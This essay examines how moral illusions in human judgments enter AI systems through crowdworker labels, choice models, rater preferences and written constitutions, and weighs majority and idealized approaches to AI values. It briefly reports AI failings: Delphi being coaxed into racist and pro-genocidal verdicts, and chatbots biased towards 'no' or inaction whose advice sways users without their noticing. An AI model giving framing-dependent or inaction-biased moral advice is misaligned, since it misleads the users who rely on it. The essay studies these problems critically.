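Even if a model's answers matched people's perfectly, they could still be wrong, because the human judgments might themselves be illusions. A model that copied people perfectly would copy the effect of muscular force on their judgments, which both Greene and his opponents regard as a mistake, while one that avoided this mistake would get a lower score. *A moral Turing test* reports that two versions of GPT-3.5, now long outdated, reproduced people's greater reluctance to approve of sacrifices that involve direct personal harm. The preference for humans over animals raises the same problem, because it counts in a model's favour in the self-driving car experiment, but Bruers would call it an illusion.

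Some researchers have therefore tried to measure more than agreement. In a roadmap published in *Nature* in 2026, Julia Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance, which is giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of morally relevant considerations. One way to test for competence is to check whether an answer changes when something morally relevant changes and stays the same otherwise. This test requires deciding beforehand what is relevant, as Greene's experiments on pushing did, but people who disagree about a verdict may still agree about which considerations are relevant to it.

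MoReBench, a test by Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues, grades a model's reasoning instead of its verdict. It contains 1,000 scenarios, each with a list of points that experts think good reasoning should include or avoid. For example, a model may earn credit for identifying who would be affected or for weighing a trade-off. Two models can therefore reach opposite conclusions and both do well. However, the experts could share a blind spot. If none of them considered what happens to the animals in a scenario, a model that mentioned the animals would get no credit for it. A model's written explanation also may not describe what produced its answer, just as people sometimes invent reasons for judgments they have already made.

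### An echo or a witness

Suppose Anna thinks she is morally allowed to keep much of what she earns, and a chatbot agrees when she asks it. She might treat this as a second opinion, but the chatbot may only be repeating what people usually write. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) point out in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* that language models tend to reproduce the most frequent patterns in their training data.

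There is evidence that language models learn more about morality than stock phrases. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examined the internal activity of 14 models as they processed moral scenarios. The activity differed between concerns such as care, fairness and loyalty in ways that corresponded to human judgments. These differences formed while the models learned to predict text, and later training altered some of them. Strengthening the activity linked to a concern changed the models' moral answers in predictable ways. So the models seem to have learned something about how human moral judgments are organized, but that is different from learning which of them are true.

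An accurate report of what people think can still be useful. Suppose there is a 0.8 probability that most people would accept a moral claim if it were true, and a 0.4 probability if it were false. Suppose also that a model repeats the majority view nine times out of ten. If Anna starts with even odds and doesn't know the majority view, the model's endorsement should raise her confidence to 64 per cent. If she already knows the majority view, the endorsement should not raise her confidence. Asking two more models would probably add little, since they learned from much of the same text.

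A model's answer reflects more than that text, because fine-tuning seems to add biases of its own. These biases make the answer more independent of public opinion, but they don't make it better evidence. If a chatbot tells Anna not to change how much she gives, its training may have produced that advice whether or not it was right.

A chatbot's agreement might be better evidence than her friends' agreement in one respect. The chatbot has no salary to protect, so its own self-interest cannot explain why it agrees with her, although the people who wrote its training text did have salaries. Agreement between models and people would be stronger evidence if they made mistakes for different reasons, but nobody has yet shown that they do.

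The reasons a model gives may be more valuable than its verdict. For example, a chatbot might point out a consequence of Anna's principle that she had overlooked. She can check whether the consequence follows and decide whether it is acceptable, without assuming that the chatbot has good judgment.

### Taking a chatbot's advice

In 2023, Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl found that ChatGPT sometimes argued for sacrificing one person to save five and sometimes against it. They then had 767 Americans read one of its answers before judging a trolley case. The participants' judgments moved towards the advice they had read, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. Most said they would have made the same judgment without the advice, so they apparently underestimated its influence.

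Danica Dillion and colleagues reported in 2025 that Americans rated advice from a newer model, GPT-4o, as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than that of the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". The advice appealed to the raters, but they had to use their own moral judgment to decide whether it was correct. Maximilian Maier, one of the researchers who found the bias towards "no", told Dolan that advice of this kind may seem compelling without being sound, and that his team had not studied how users react to biased advice.

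The experiment on trolley advice used an early version of ChatGPT and recorded people's answers immediately, so it does not show how much today's chatbots change people's moral views in the long run. But it does give users a reason to be careful. A chatbot may answer "no" when a user asks whether to leave the call, and also when she asks whether to stay on it. Before following such advice, she could ask the question both ways and let the chatbot answer in its own words. If its recommendation depends on how she asked, she should not rely on it.

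## Building machine ethics from human moral judgments

The quality of a chatbot's moral advice depends partly on the human judgments its developers used to build it. Developers have trained models on people's verdicts about everyday acts, fitted formulas to people's choices between two options, rewarded chatbots for answers that raters prefer, and written principles for a model to apply. Any of these methods can introduce a moral illusion into the model, and a test of whether the model agrees with people will usually miss it.

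### Learning from verdicts

The Allen Institute for AI released Delphi in October 2021. A user typed in a description of an act, and the model returned a short judgment, such as that helping a friend is good and that helping a friend spread fake news is bad. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained it on 1.7 million judgments from crowdworkers, as they describe in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021). The training repeatedly adjusted the model to make it more likely to give the crowdworkers' judgment of each description. On descriptions that were not in its training data, Delphi matched the crowdworkers' judgments 92.8 per cent of the time, compared with 60.2 per cent for GPT-3, a general language model of the time.

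An illusion that most crowdworkers share would enter this system through the labels. The accuracy test would not detect it, because the test's answers come from crowdworkers too.

Users soon found mistakes of another kind. Carnegie Council's *Money Can’t Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi labeled spending $15 billion on Christmas presents for one's children wasteful but spending $15 million okay. Visitors also got it to produce racist and pro-genocidal verdicts, and a disclaimer appeared on the website within days. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* mentions that Delphi rated "becoming a robot" bad but "becoming a cyborg" acceptable. Few people share these reactions, so they are probably errors in how the model generalized from its labels. Rewording a question can expose such errors, but it won't expose a prejudice that affects every version equally.

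In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, the journal version of their work, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested Delphi for prejudice. They combined 38 human rights with 213 groups of people to make statements such as "poor people have the right to own property", and counted every disagreement as an error. Delphi disagreed with 1.3 per cent of the statements overall, and with about 6 per cent of those about groups defined by wealth or class. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the overall figure fell to 0.2 per cent.

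This change alters the question's meaning, because "have the right" can describe the law or what happens in practice. People in North Korea do lack many of these rights in practice, so some of the disagreements may reflect actual conditions. That explanation works less well for poor people's right to own property, which they have in most countries.

To correct Delphi, the researchers then collected new judgments on questions it had answered badly and retrained it on them, which reduced the 1.3 per cent to 0.7. They also built a version that splits an act into parts, such as a genocide and the jobs it would create. This version combines Delphi's verdicts on the parts and on paraphrases with ten moral rules, such as a rule against killing, and selects the answer that leaves the fewest contradictions. It can catch an isolated verdict in favour of genocide but, like reflective equilibrium, can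 leave a coherent prejudice in place.

Jiang and colleagues present Delphi as a step towards a procedure that Rawls proposed in 1951, in which a philosopher would look for patterns in many people's moral judgments. Rawls wanted these to be considered judgments. Crowdworkers who label short phrases have nothing to gain from their answers, as Rawls would have wanted, but they know almost none of the facts of the case.

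### Weighing an ox

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, argue that a model like Delphi would be unsafe however accurately it predicted people's judgments. They recall a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the average guess came very close. They think it is a mistake to treat morality the same way, because no scale can show which moral answer is right.

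A moral realist may reply that moral questions do have right answers, but she should still be wary of averaging people's judgments, because averaging does not cancel out a prejudice they share. Talat and colleagues give the example of discrimination against Roma, which most people in some parts of Europe support.

They also object that Delphi's developers called it descriptive although its answers told people what was right. "It's wrong" does not mean the same as "most of our crowdworkers would call this wrong". Some answers were not about morality. Delphi's response to drinking soy milk with a soy allergy was "It's bad", which is sensible medical advice. Someone who disagrees with a verdict also has nobody to argue with, because no crowdworker made that judgment or can answer for it.

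These are good objections to the way Delphi presented its answers. If the website had described each answer as a prediction about a particular group of Americans, fewer people would have mistaken it for moral advice. Talat and colleagues go further and recommend building safety into machines, as car makers do with seat belts, without trying to make the machines reason about ethics. That is harder with a chatbot, because people ask it how to treat their parents and partners, and even a cautious answer depends on some view of what matters.

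### Choosing who dies

Researchers can also infer what people care about from the choices they make. The best-known example is the Moral Machine, a website where visitors saw a self-driving car about to crash and chose whether it should stay on course or swerve. The cases varied nine factors, including the number of people who would die, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed nearly 40 million of these decisions from 233 countries and territories.

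MIT News reported that the strongest preferences were for saving humans over other animals, many people over a few, and the young over the old. The preference for the young was weaker in a group of countries that included many in Asia.

The Moral Machine, an online experiment that asked visitors whom a self-driving car should spare, gave them no way to answer that the car should ignore age or status. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that this design created an apparent preference for treating lives unequally. When they ran studies that included the missing option, people overwhelmingly wanted cars to treat human lives equally.

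The two results may be compatible. A woman who has to choose between saving a girl and saving an old man may save the girl, and still oppose a rule that makes cars aim at old men. A manufacturer needs a rule, so the second judgment is more useful to it. The cases also left out the uncertainty of a real accident, in which a car cannot reliably predict who will die and cannot detect anyone's social status. Collecting more decisions would not have revealed either problem, because every visitor faced the same kind of choice.

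To turn choices into predictions, researchers often use the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each option a score, usually by adding up points for its features, and then calculates:

probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose two patients need a kidney, and the model gives 0.1 points for each year of life a patient would gain and 0.5 for each child who depends on her. The first patient would gain 25 years and has no children, so she scores 2.5. The second would gain 10 years and has two children, so she scores 2. The model predicts people will choose the first patient 62 per cent of the time. Researchers adjust the points until the predictions fit people's actual choices.

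A model built from people's moral judgments picks up whatever influences those judgments, including prejudice. If participants tend to choose against obese patients, the model will subtract points for obesity, whether or not obesity ought to count. Testing the model on more of their choices won't reveal a mistake, because the same reaction influences those choices too.

### The same patients two weeks running

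A model of someone's choices is also less useful if their priorities keep changing. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues asked people in up to ten sessions over two weeks which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, six of which appeared in every session with the patients and their features in a different order. The larger of the two experiments had 52 people in its analysis.

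Participants departed from their own usual choice at most 1 per cent of the time in three clear cases, but 12 to 14 per cent of the time in three controversial ones. Given how much participants varied, two answers from the same person to the same controversial case would conflict more often, roughly one time in five, because either answer could be the unusual one. Only five of the 52 participants gave the same answer every time in all six cases.

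Carelessness does not seem to explain this. In the controversial cases, people took longer when they departed from their usual choice, averaging about 14 seconds in one case compared with 9 otherwise. They were least consistent when their other choices implied that the two patients had nearly equal claims. Some may have been indifferent and picked either patient, which isn't inconsistent, though Boerstler and colleagues point out that the patients would not be indifferent.

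The researchers also fitted a separate model to each of a person's sessions. Two models of the same person agreed on 80 per cent of all possible pairs of patients. Sixty choices are too few to fit a model precisely, but this explains only some of the disagreement. When the researchers did the same with answers from a rule that never changed, the models agreed on 89 per cent.

A developer who asks each question only once can rely on the answers to clear cases, but not on those to close calls, which are more informative. If one patient is better off on every measure that matters, choosing her reveals nothing about how many extra years of life a participant thinks would outweigh having a dependent child. Asking again on other days and using each person's most common answer would remove some of the noise, but it would not reveal an illusion, because illusions persist when the question is repeated.

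Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger study and analysed the answers of 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Participants changed their answers to a repeated pair 6 to 20 per cent of the time on average, depending on the pair. The researchers also trained a neural network on each person's choices. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and apparent priorities were both relatively unstable than for people who were relatively stable in both.

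Many of the more stable participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what they cared about, or become tired and looked for a shortcut. A developer should follow the change in the first case and ignore it in the second, but the choices could look the same in both. Keswani and colleagues conclude that developers also need to ask people for their reasons. Interviews in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) support this. When the interviewer asked them why, two participants changed their minds about whether a patient's dependents should matter. Four others wanted more information before giving a firm answer.

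### Removing ignorance, confusion and bias

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who used framing effects to argue against intuitionism, is a co-author of both kidney studies. In *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (2021), he and Joshua August Skorburg proposed using AI to estimate what people would judge without ignorance, confusion or bias. Their main example was also kidney allocation. Researchers would ask people which features of a patient ought to matter, have them choose between patients, and model their choices. They would then try to correct the model for people's mistakes.

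Ignorance is the easiest of these to correct. Suppose a woman gives heavy drinkers low priority for a new kidney because she believes they will ruin it. Researchers can tell her how often this happens and ask her again. They could reduce confusion by showing her fewer features at a time or pointing out where her answers conflict.

Bias is harder to correct, because somebody has to decide what counts as a bias. Suppose the woman says that obesity should not matter, but the model of her choices subtracts 0.3 points for it. One patient is obese and would gain 12 years of life, which gives her 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9 points. Another is not obese and would gain 10 years, which gives her 1 point. The uncorrected model ranks the second patient higher. If the researchers remove the penalty, the first patient gets the kidney.

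The woman's own view of what should matter seems a fair standard, since it does not impose the researchers' morality on her. But she might have called obesity irrelevant only because saying otherwise sounded unkind, or her choices might reflect a good reason that she has not managed to put into words. Singer would probably trust her principle, while Kamm would look more closely at her reactions to cases.

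Comparing what people say with what they choose also misses any prejudice that affects both. For example, a man might sincerely believe that people with criminal records deserve a kidney less, and choose accordingly. Researchers who removed that factor would be overruling him, and should not describe the result as an improved version of his own judgment.

The researchers' moral views could therefore determine the outcome. A consequentialist might treat a preference for inaction as a bias and remove it, while a deontologist might keep it as a moral insight. Researchers could limit this power by correcting only for influences that both sides reject, such as the order of the patients on the screen, and publishing the results with and without each further correction. This would leave some illusions in place, but it would prevent researchers from presenting their own intuitions as everyone's.

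### What raters prefer

Since Delphi and the Moral Machine, companies have made moral judgment part of the general training of their chatbots, instead of giving it to a separate model. In one common method, raters pick the better of two answers to the same request. The company fits a scoring model to their choices, often with the same formula that researchers use for kidney patients, and then trains the chatbot to give answers with higher scores.

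Raters judge whole answers, so they may pick bad moral advice because it is better written. Training can also exaggerate a modest preference. If 70 per cent of raters prefer an answer that advises someone to leave things as they are, that answer scores about 0.85 points more than its rival on the Bradley–Terry model. A chatbot trained to maximize its score might then give the same advice nearly every time. This might contribute to chatbots' bias towards inaction.

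A company can find careless raters by checking whether they agree with the others, but this check will not reveal an illusion that the raters share, because a shared illusion makes them agree more.

### Written principles

Developers can also write down the standards they want a model to follow. In a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model drafts an answer, critiques it against a written principle, and rewrites it. The model, instead of human raters, then picks which of two answers better fits the principles.

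Written principles have an advantage over millions of labels, because anyone can read a principle and object to it. But the writers' moral illusions may shape the principles, and the model's learned reactions may shape how it applies them. A rule against causing harm, for example, does not settle whether John harms the tennis player by keeping quiet about the salad dressing. A model biased towards inaction may conclude that he doesn't, and nobody could have predicted that by reading the rule.

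Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*, reported that the company was moving away from a simple list of principles. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* summarizes the central aim as for Claude to be "a good, wise, and virtuous agent", including when it is uncertain about morality. Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude's constitution*, acknowledge that several Claude models contributed to the text. A mistake that an earlier model learned from people could therefore enter the standards for later models.

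In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic comes close to recommending reflective equilibrium. It asks Claude to approach moral questions with the humility it would bring to open empirical ones, and to adjust principles and intuitions in light of each other. It wants widely shared values to constrain Claude's actions more than the conclusions Claude may reach in discussion. If an argument leads Claude towards an act that seriously conflicts with those values, Claude should take this as a strong sign that the reasoning has gone wrong.

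That is sensible protection against a clever argument for doing something terrible, since a flaw in the argument is usually more likely than a mistake in the ban on murder. It would also make Claude slow to act on a sound argument against a widely shared illusion. If Bruers is right about animals, for example, Claude could say so in a discussion but would normally keep acting conventionally.

OpenAI's Model Spec, the corresponding document for ChatGPT, has put more emphasis on neutrality. The February 2025 version told models to take an objective point of view by default and to describe the significant positions on a disputed question fairly. This leaves users to weigh their own intuitions, but somebody still has to decide which questions are open to dispute. If nearly everyone in a society shared an illusion, a question about it might not seem disputed. Describing the positions is also not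 enough when a model has to act, for example when an assistant managing a hospital's waiting list has to put one patient first.

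## Whose values an AI should follow

People disagree about which patients should come first on a hospital's waiting list, so the developers of an AI assistant that manages the list have to decide whose judgments it should follow. If moral intuitions are evidence of independent moral facts, the developers should look for the people whose intuitions are most reliable. If intuitions only express what people care about, no one's can be more reliable than anyone else's, and the developers should look for a fair way to represent everybody.

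Suppose the hospital is in a country where most people find it acceptable to treat high-caste patients first. They believe that low-caste people feel less pain, and few of them have ever had to defend the custom. If they learned that low-caste people feel just as much pain and thought carefully about the custom, most would reject it.

A developer looking for reliable judges might prefer people who know the medical facts and gain nothing from the custom, rather than simply asking the majority. But she has no list of moral truths to test them against, so she may end up choosing people who agree with her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) reports another objection, from the political philosopher David Estlund. Even if some people are better judges, nobody can identify them beyond reasonable doubt, so the people left out could rightfully object to being ruled by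 them.

A developer who wants to represent people fairly has a different problem, which is whether to represent their values as they are or as they would be on reflection. Building the majority's present view into the assistant would leave out low-caste patients, who belong to the society too, and most of the majority would abandon that view if they knew more.

### A hundred and one judges

In 1785, the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet proved a theorem that seems to give realists a reason to trust majorities. It assumes that every judge has the same probability of being right, above one half, and that the judges are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these assumptions, the majority's chance of error shrinks towards zero as the number of judges grows.

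For 101 judges who are each right 60 per cent of the time, the calculation is:

probability of a correct majority = sum of C(101, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(101 − k), for k from 51 to 101

Here C(101, k) is the number of ways to pick k judges out of 101. The majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. But suppose the question produces an illusion in all the judges, so that each is right only 40 per cent of the time. The majority is then right about 2 per cent of the time, and adding more judges makes it even less likely to be right.

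In practice, nobody knows beforehand which questions produce an illusion. The last column of this table assumes that three in ten do:

| Number of judges | Majority right, no illusion | Majority right, shared illusion | Majority right, illusion on 3 questions in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 54% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% | 60% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 69% |
| 1,001 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 0% | 70% |

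These judges, who are right 54 per cent of the time, tend to make mistakes on the same questions, so the majority can't be right more than 70 per cent of the time, however many people take part. If their mistakes were independent, the majority of a large enough crowd would almost never be wrong.

A secret ballot stops people from copying one another, but it does not make their mistakes independent. Dietrich and List make this point about juries in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*. Jurors usually see the same evidence, and if it is misleading, a larger jury will be misled too. People who judge moral questions may likewise share an upbringing, a language and a kind of mind. Surveying more countries would not remove the effect of muscular force on trolley judgments, for example, because it appears in every region tested.

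Bringing in different kinds of judges can help more than adding more of the same kind. If people who were right 70 per cent of the time replaced 41 of the 101 judges under the illusion, the majority's chance of being right would rise from one in fifty to about two in three. In the hospital example, low-caste patients might be more accurate judges, since they know how much pain they feel.

The theorem does not require moral realism. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, it needs only some fact that makes an answer correct and does not depend on how the group decides. An anti-realist could say that the correct answer is whatever people would accept on reflection, as long as that is settled before they vote. A majority can therefore be wrong about its own deeper values, as it is in the imagined country, and adding more voters would only produce the same wrong answer.

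### Adding up present views

Even without illusions, it is hard to combine people's views fairly. Suppose that the public divides into three equal groups, which rank three rules for the waiting list like this:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Most urgent | Longest wait | Greatest benefit |
| Group 2 | Longest wait | Greatest benefit | Most urgent |
| Group 3 | Greatest benefit | Most urgent | Longest wait |

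Two thirds of people prefer a rule based on urgency to one based on waiting time, two thirds prefer waiting time to benefit, and two thirds prefer benefit to urgency. Whichever rule the assistant follows, there is another that most people prefer to it. If they vote on two rules at a time, whoever sets the order of the votes can determine the winner.

Condorcet discovered this problem too. Kenneth Arrow later proved that with three or more options, no method of combining individual rankings into a group ranking can always meet a few modest conditions. These include that no single person dictates the result, and that the group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

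These results rule out a perfect method, but an imperfect one can still be useful, and many groups have no such cycle. A vote also has an advantage over a philosopher's theory. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) notes that democratic procedures can make a decision legitimate because people have endorsed it, rather than merely heard a good argument for it.

AI companies have consulted the public about their models' values on a small scale. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. The two organisations turned the rules with broad support into a constitution and trained a model on it. About half of its ideas matched those in Anthropic's own constitution. In 2025, OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people from several countries, found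 that they mostly agreed with its Model Spec, and changed some of the passages they disagreed with.

The strongest objection to building an AI on people's actual views is that the AI will copy their shared mistakes. In the imagined country, a vote would put high-caste patients first. Requiring support from every group would protect the low-caste minority from new rules against them, but it would also block a rule abolishing the custom of treating high-caste patients first. If the constitution then said nothing about caste, the assistant could still learn the custom from the hospital's old records.

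Victims of an injustice may not vote against it either. Gabriel cites Amartya Sen's observation that people who have had hard lives often learn to expect little. Low-caste patients who have always waited longest may say in a survey that the system is fair.

### Principles for people who disagree

Gabriel recommends that developers look for principles that people with different moral views could accept as fair, rather than try to find the true moral theory and program it into a machine. He doubts that any existing theory captures the whole truth. Even someone who had found the truth could not expect to convince everyone else, because reasonable people disagree about values. Building that theory into a powerful technology anyway would impose it on people who disagree with it.

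One possibility is what Rawls called an overlapping consensus, in which people accept the same principles for different reasons. For example, a religious believer may support human rights because she thinks human life is sacred, and an atheist because she thinks rights promote welfare. Gabriel does not want to leave everything to the consensus within each society, since some societies accept oppressive practices. Human rights would presumably rule out ranking patients by caste.

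They would not tell the assistant how to rank the patients otherwise. Gabriel points out that the widely supported rights against being harmed give little guidance, and that rights to goods such as health care give more guidance but have less support. More detailed agreement is hard to find. Anna Jobin and colleagues examined 84 sets of AI guidelines in 2019 and found that they converged on five principles, including transparency and fairness, but differed substantially on what the principles meant and how to apply them.

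Another possibility is to ask what people would choose behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which they do not know their own moral beliefs or place in society. A person who did not know her caste would have no reason to choose the custom and a strong reason to reject it.

Both methods still rely on moral intuitions, since they start from the idea that people are free and equal. A defender of caste would deny this, and he could complain that Gabriel has imposed a morality on him after all, though a much less detailed one than a complete theory. This seems acceptable, because any procedure for resolving the disagreement must assume something about whose views count.

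A more worrying objection is that everyone who takes part might share an illusion. If only humans choose the principles, and they know that they are human, the veil gives them no self-interested reason to protect animals. Bruers would expect them to write a widely held prejudice into the rules. Gabriel warns more generally against tying AI too closely to present morality, noting that people in the past accepted serious injustices.

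### What people would want if they knew more

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that a very powerful AI should follow idealized values instead of present ones. He imagines Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, when it is in box B. Someone who knows this and hands him box A does what Fred asked but doesn't give him what he wants. Similarly, people in the imagined country who want hospitals to relieve the worst pain first are asking for the wrong ranking, because they are mistaken about who is in pain.

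Yudkowsky wanted the AI to correct for more than factual mistakes by predicting what people would want if they also thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had developed together for longer. The AI would act only where these predicted wishes agreed. This would not be a simple majority vote, since a strong and clear preference held by 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60 per cent. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition: A Meta-Level Approach to Machine Ethics*, Tarleton (2010) explains that the proposal is attractive because developers would build a system to discover what goals people would want on reflection, instead of programming in a particular moral theory.

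The method would reject the caste custom if it worked, but nobody knows how to build it. According to the LessWrong Wiki, Yudkowsky considered the proposal obsolete almost as soon as he published it.

A more basic difficulty is that people might not have one set of values that they would reach on reflection. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) considers the view that what is valuable for a person depends on what an idealized version of her would value. He points out that humans have a jumble of conflicting desires, habits and principles, rather than a list of final goals that idealization could leave unchanged while correcting their other beliefs. Different ways of resolving these conflicts could produce different values.

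For example, suppose that a novel contains no false statements or bad arguments but turns most of its readers from altruists into egoists. An altruist learns that it would change her too. She should be an egoist if her idealized self has read the book, and remain an altruist if not. She may reasonably regard the book as brainwashing before she reads it, even though she would say afterward that it had opened her eyes.

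The order in which people learn things could matter too. Most citizens of the imagined country might reject the custom for good if they first spent a month with low-caste patients, but if they spent that month with its most eloquent defender, they might find reasons to keep it that survived everything they learned afterwards. The assumption that they would reject it on reflection is therefore unclear until someone specifies the kind of reflection.

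A realist could answer that the best procedure is the one that leads people to the truth, although she would have no independent way to tell which procedure that is. An anti-realist who defines value by the result of idealization cannot give this answer, because on her view there is no truth independent of the procedure for it to find. She could choose the procedure that people now prefer, but their preferences about how to reflect may contain some of the mistakes she wants to correct. She could instead choose the procedure their idealized selves would prefer, but she would first need a procedure to determine what those selves are like.

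People might also fail to recognise the result as theirs. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who recommends filling the world with intricate patterns of light that compute something no human can understand. The present Carlsmith would rather have happy puppies. His enhanced self says this would be a terrible mistake, but the present Carlsmith cannot tell whether that self has seen something precious or become an alien. Carlsmith concludes that people have to decide how much authority to give their hypothetical selves, and cannot leave the choice of values to them.

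Yudkowsky anticipated part of this. He used "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as she is now, and he wanted greater distance to count against acting on the wish. He also set a lower standard for preventing something than for bringing it about. If people's distant future selves loved cheesecake for reasons nobody can now understand, an AI should not make everyone eat it, but it might stop people from destroying all the cheesecakes. This is a sensible precaution, though it would not always lead to the right choice. In the hospital, a reform prevents one harm and may bring about another, so somebody has to decide whether to describe it as preventing harm or causing it.

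### Screening public intuitions

In *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) propose a method that uses people's actual intuitions but does not accept them all. Researchers first collect the intuitions of a representative group and remove those that depend on the order or wording of the questions. They also make sure that participants understand the facts and have time to think. Policymakers and experts, informed where possible by citizens' juries, then compare the remaining intuitions with several serious moral theories. An intuition gains support if it is widespread and fits many of the theories. If it conflicts with most reasonable theories, policymakers should reject it, however popular it is.

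The collective method has a more limited aim than individual reflective equilibrium. It is meant to produce a defensible policy without settling which theory is correct.

Savulescu and colleagues apply the method to the Moral Machine experiment on self-driving cars. Participants preferred to save women over men, but Kantians, utilitarians and contractualists would all reject sex as a reason to save one person over another, so cars should ignore it. Participants also preferred to save more people. Utilitarians and contractualists would agree, while a strict egalitarian might toss a coin to give everyone an equal chance. In another study, 107 of 109 people chose to save five people rather than toss a coin to decide between saving five and saving one. Savulescu and colleagues conclude that there is a strong case for letting the preference for saving more people shape policy.

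The method would also rule out the caste custom. Correcting the belief about pain would probably reduce support for the custom, and none of the three theories would justify any support that remained.

The results of screening popular intuitions against moral theories depend heavily on who does the screening and which theories they consult. Savulescu and colleagues worry that relying on moral theory alone would replace the tyranny of the majority with "the tyranny of the unusual few", because theories depend on philosophers' intuitions. Their own method gives philosophers less power but still lets them veto popular views. Agreement between several theories is also weaker evidence than it looks if the philosophers who built them had similar intuitions. In hard cases, a popular intuition often fits some theories but not others, and the method has no rule for deciding between them.

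The car example shows how screening can miss a mistake. Bigman and Gray found that most people wanted cars to treat all lives equally, an option the Moral Machine experiment had left out. Savulescu and colleagues judged the experiment's data fairly robust, partly because the sample was huge and different groups had similar preferences, but neither of these could reveal a preference that participants had no way to express.

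Collective reflective equilibrium is moving into practice. In June 2026, the Experimental Philosophy Blog carried a job notice for a national programme in Singapore that uses the method in several fields, including AI. Tsiakiri, Yeo and Savulescu compare the method with referendums in *Eliciting normative judgments for ethically and politically legitimate policy-making*, and argue that a referendum often gives only a coarse answer that leaves out people's reasons. One of them helped to invent the method, so the comparison is not independent, but the criticism of referendums is fair. A vote for the caste custom would not show that people supported it because of a false belief about pain. A developer who knew their reason could correct the belief and ask them again.

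### Correcting mistakes without a final answer

An AI that follows people's current moral views may make their mistakes harder to correct. If the hospital's assistant recommends treating high-caste patients first, its recommendations will become part of the records used to train the next assistant. People also seem to adopt moral advice from chatbots without noticing its influence. If assistants across a country treated the custom as normal, people there might never do the reflection that would have led them to end it.

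Idealization is meant to prevent this, but it could make a different mistake permanent. If developers chose a bad procedure and gave the result final authority, they could dismiss any objection by saying that wiser versions of the objectors would agree with the AI. Yudkowsky thought that in ordinary life, once a friend has heard your argument and still disagrees, you should not claim to be following his deeper wishes.

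It therefore seems best to idealize in small steps that people can check. The developers in the imagined country could publish the evidence about pain, let citizens hear from low-caste patients, and ask them again about the waiting list. If most people change their minds, the assistant can follow a view they actually hold rather than a guess about what they would think after a thousand years. Realists could accept this because it removes a known source of error, and anti-realists could accept it because it brings people's judgments closer to what they care about.

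If most people still favour the custom, realists and anti-realists may disagree about what the developers should do. There is a strong case for refusing to build caste into the assistant even then, because the people it would harm have not agreed to it and could not reasonably be expected to. The developers would then be relying on their own judgment about equality, and they should say so rather than claim to have discovered what the majority really wants.

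Making the assistant easy to revise reduces the harm from getting this wrong, but not equally for everyone. The hospital can change the ranking if it later regrets either ignoring caste or following the custom, but if it followed the custom, the change would come too late for the patients who died while waiting.
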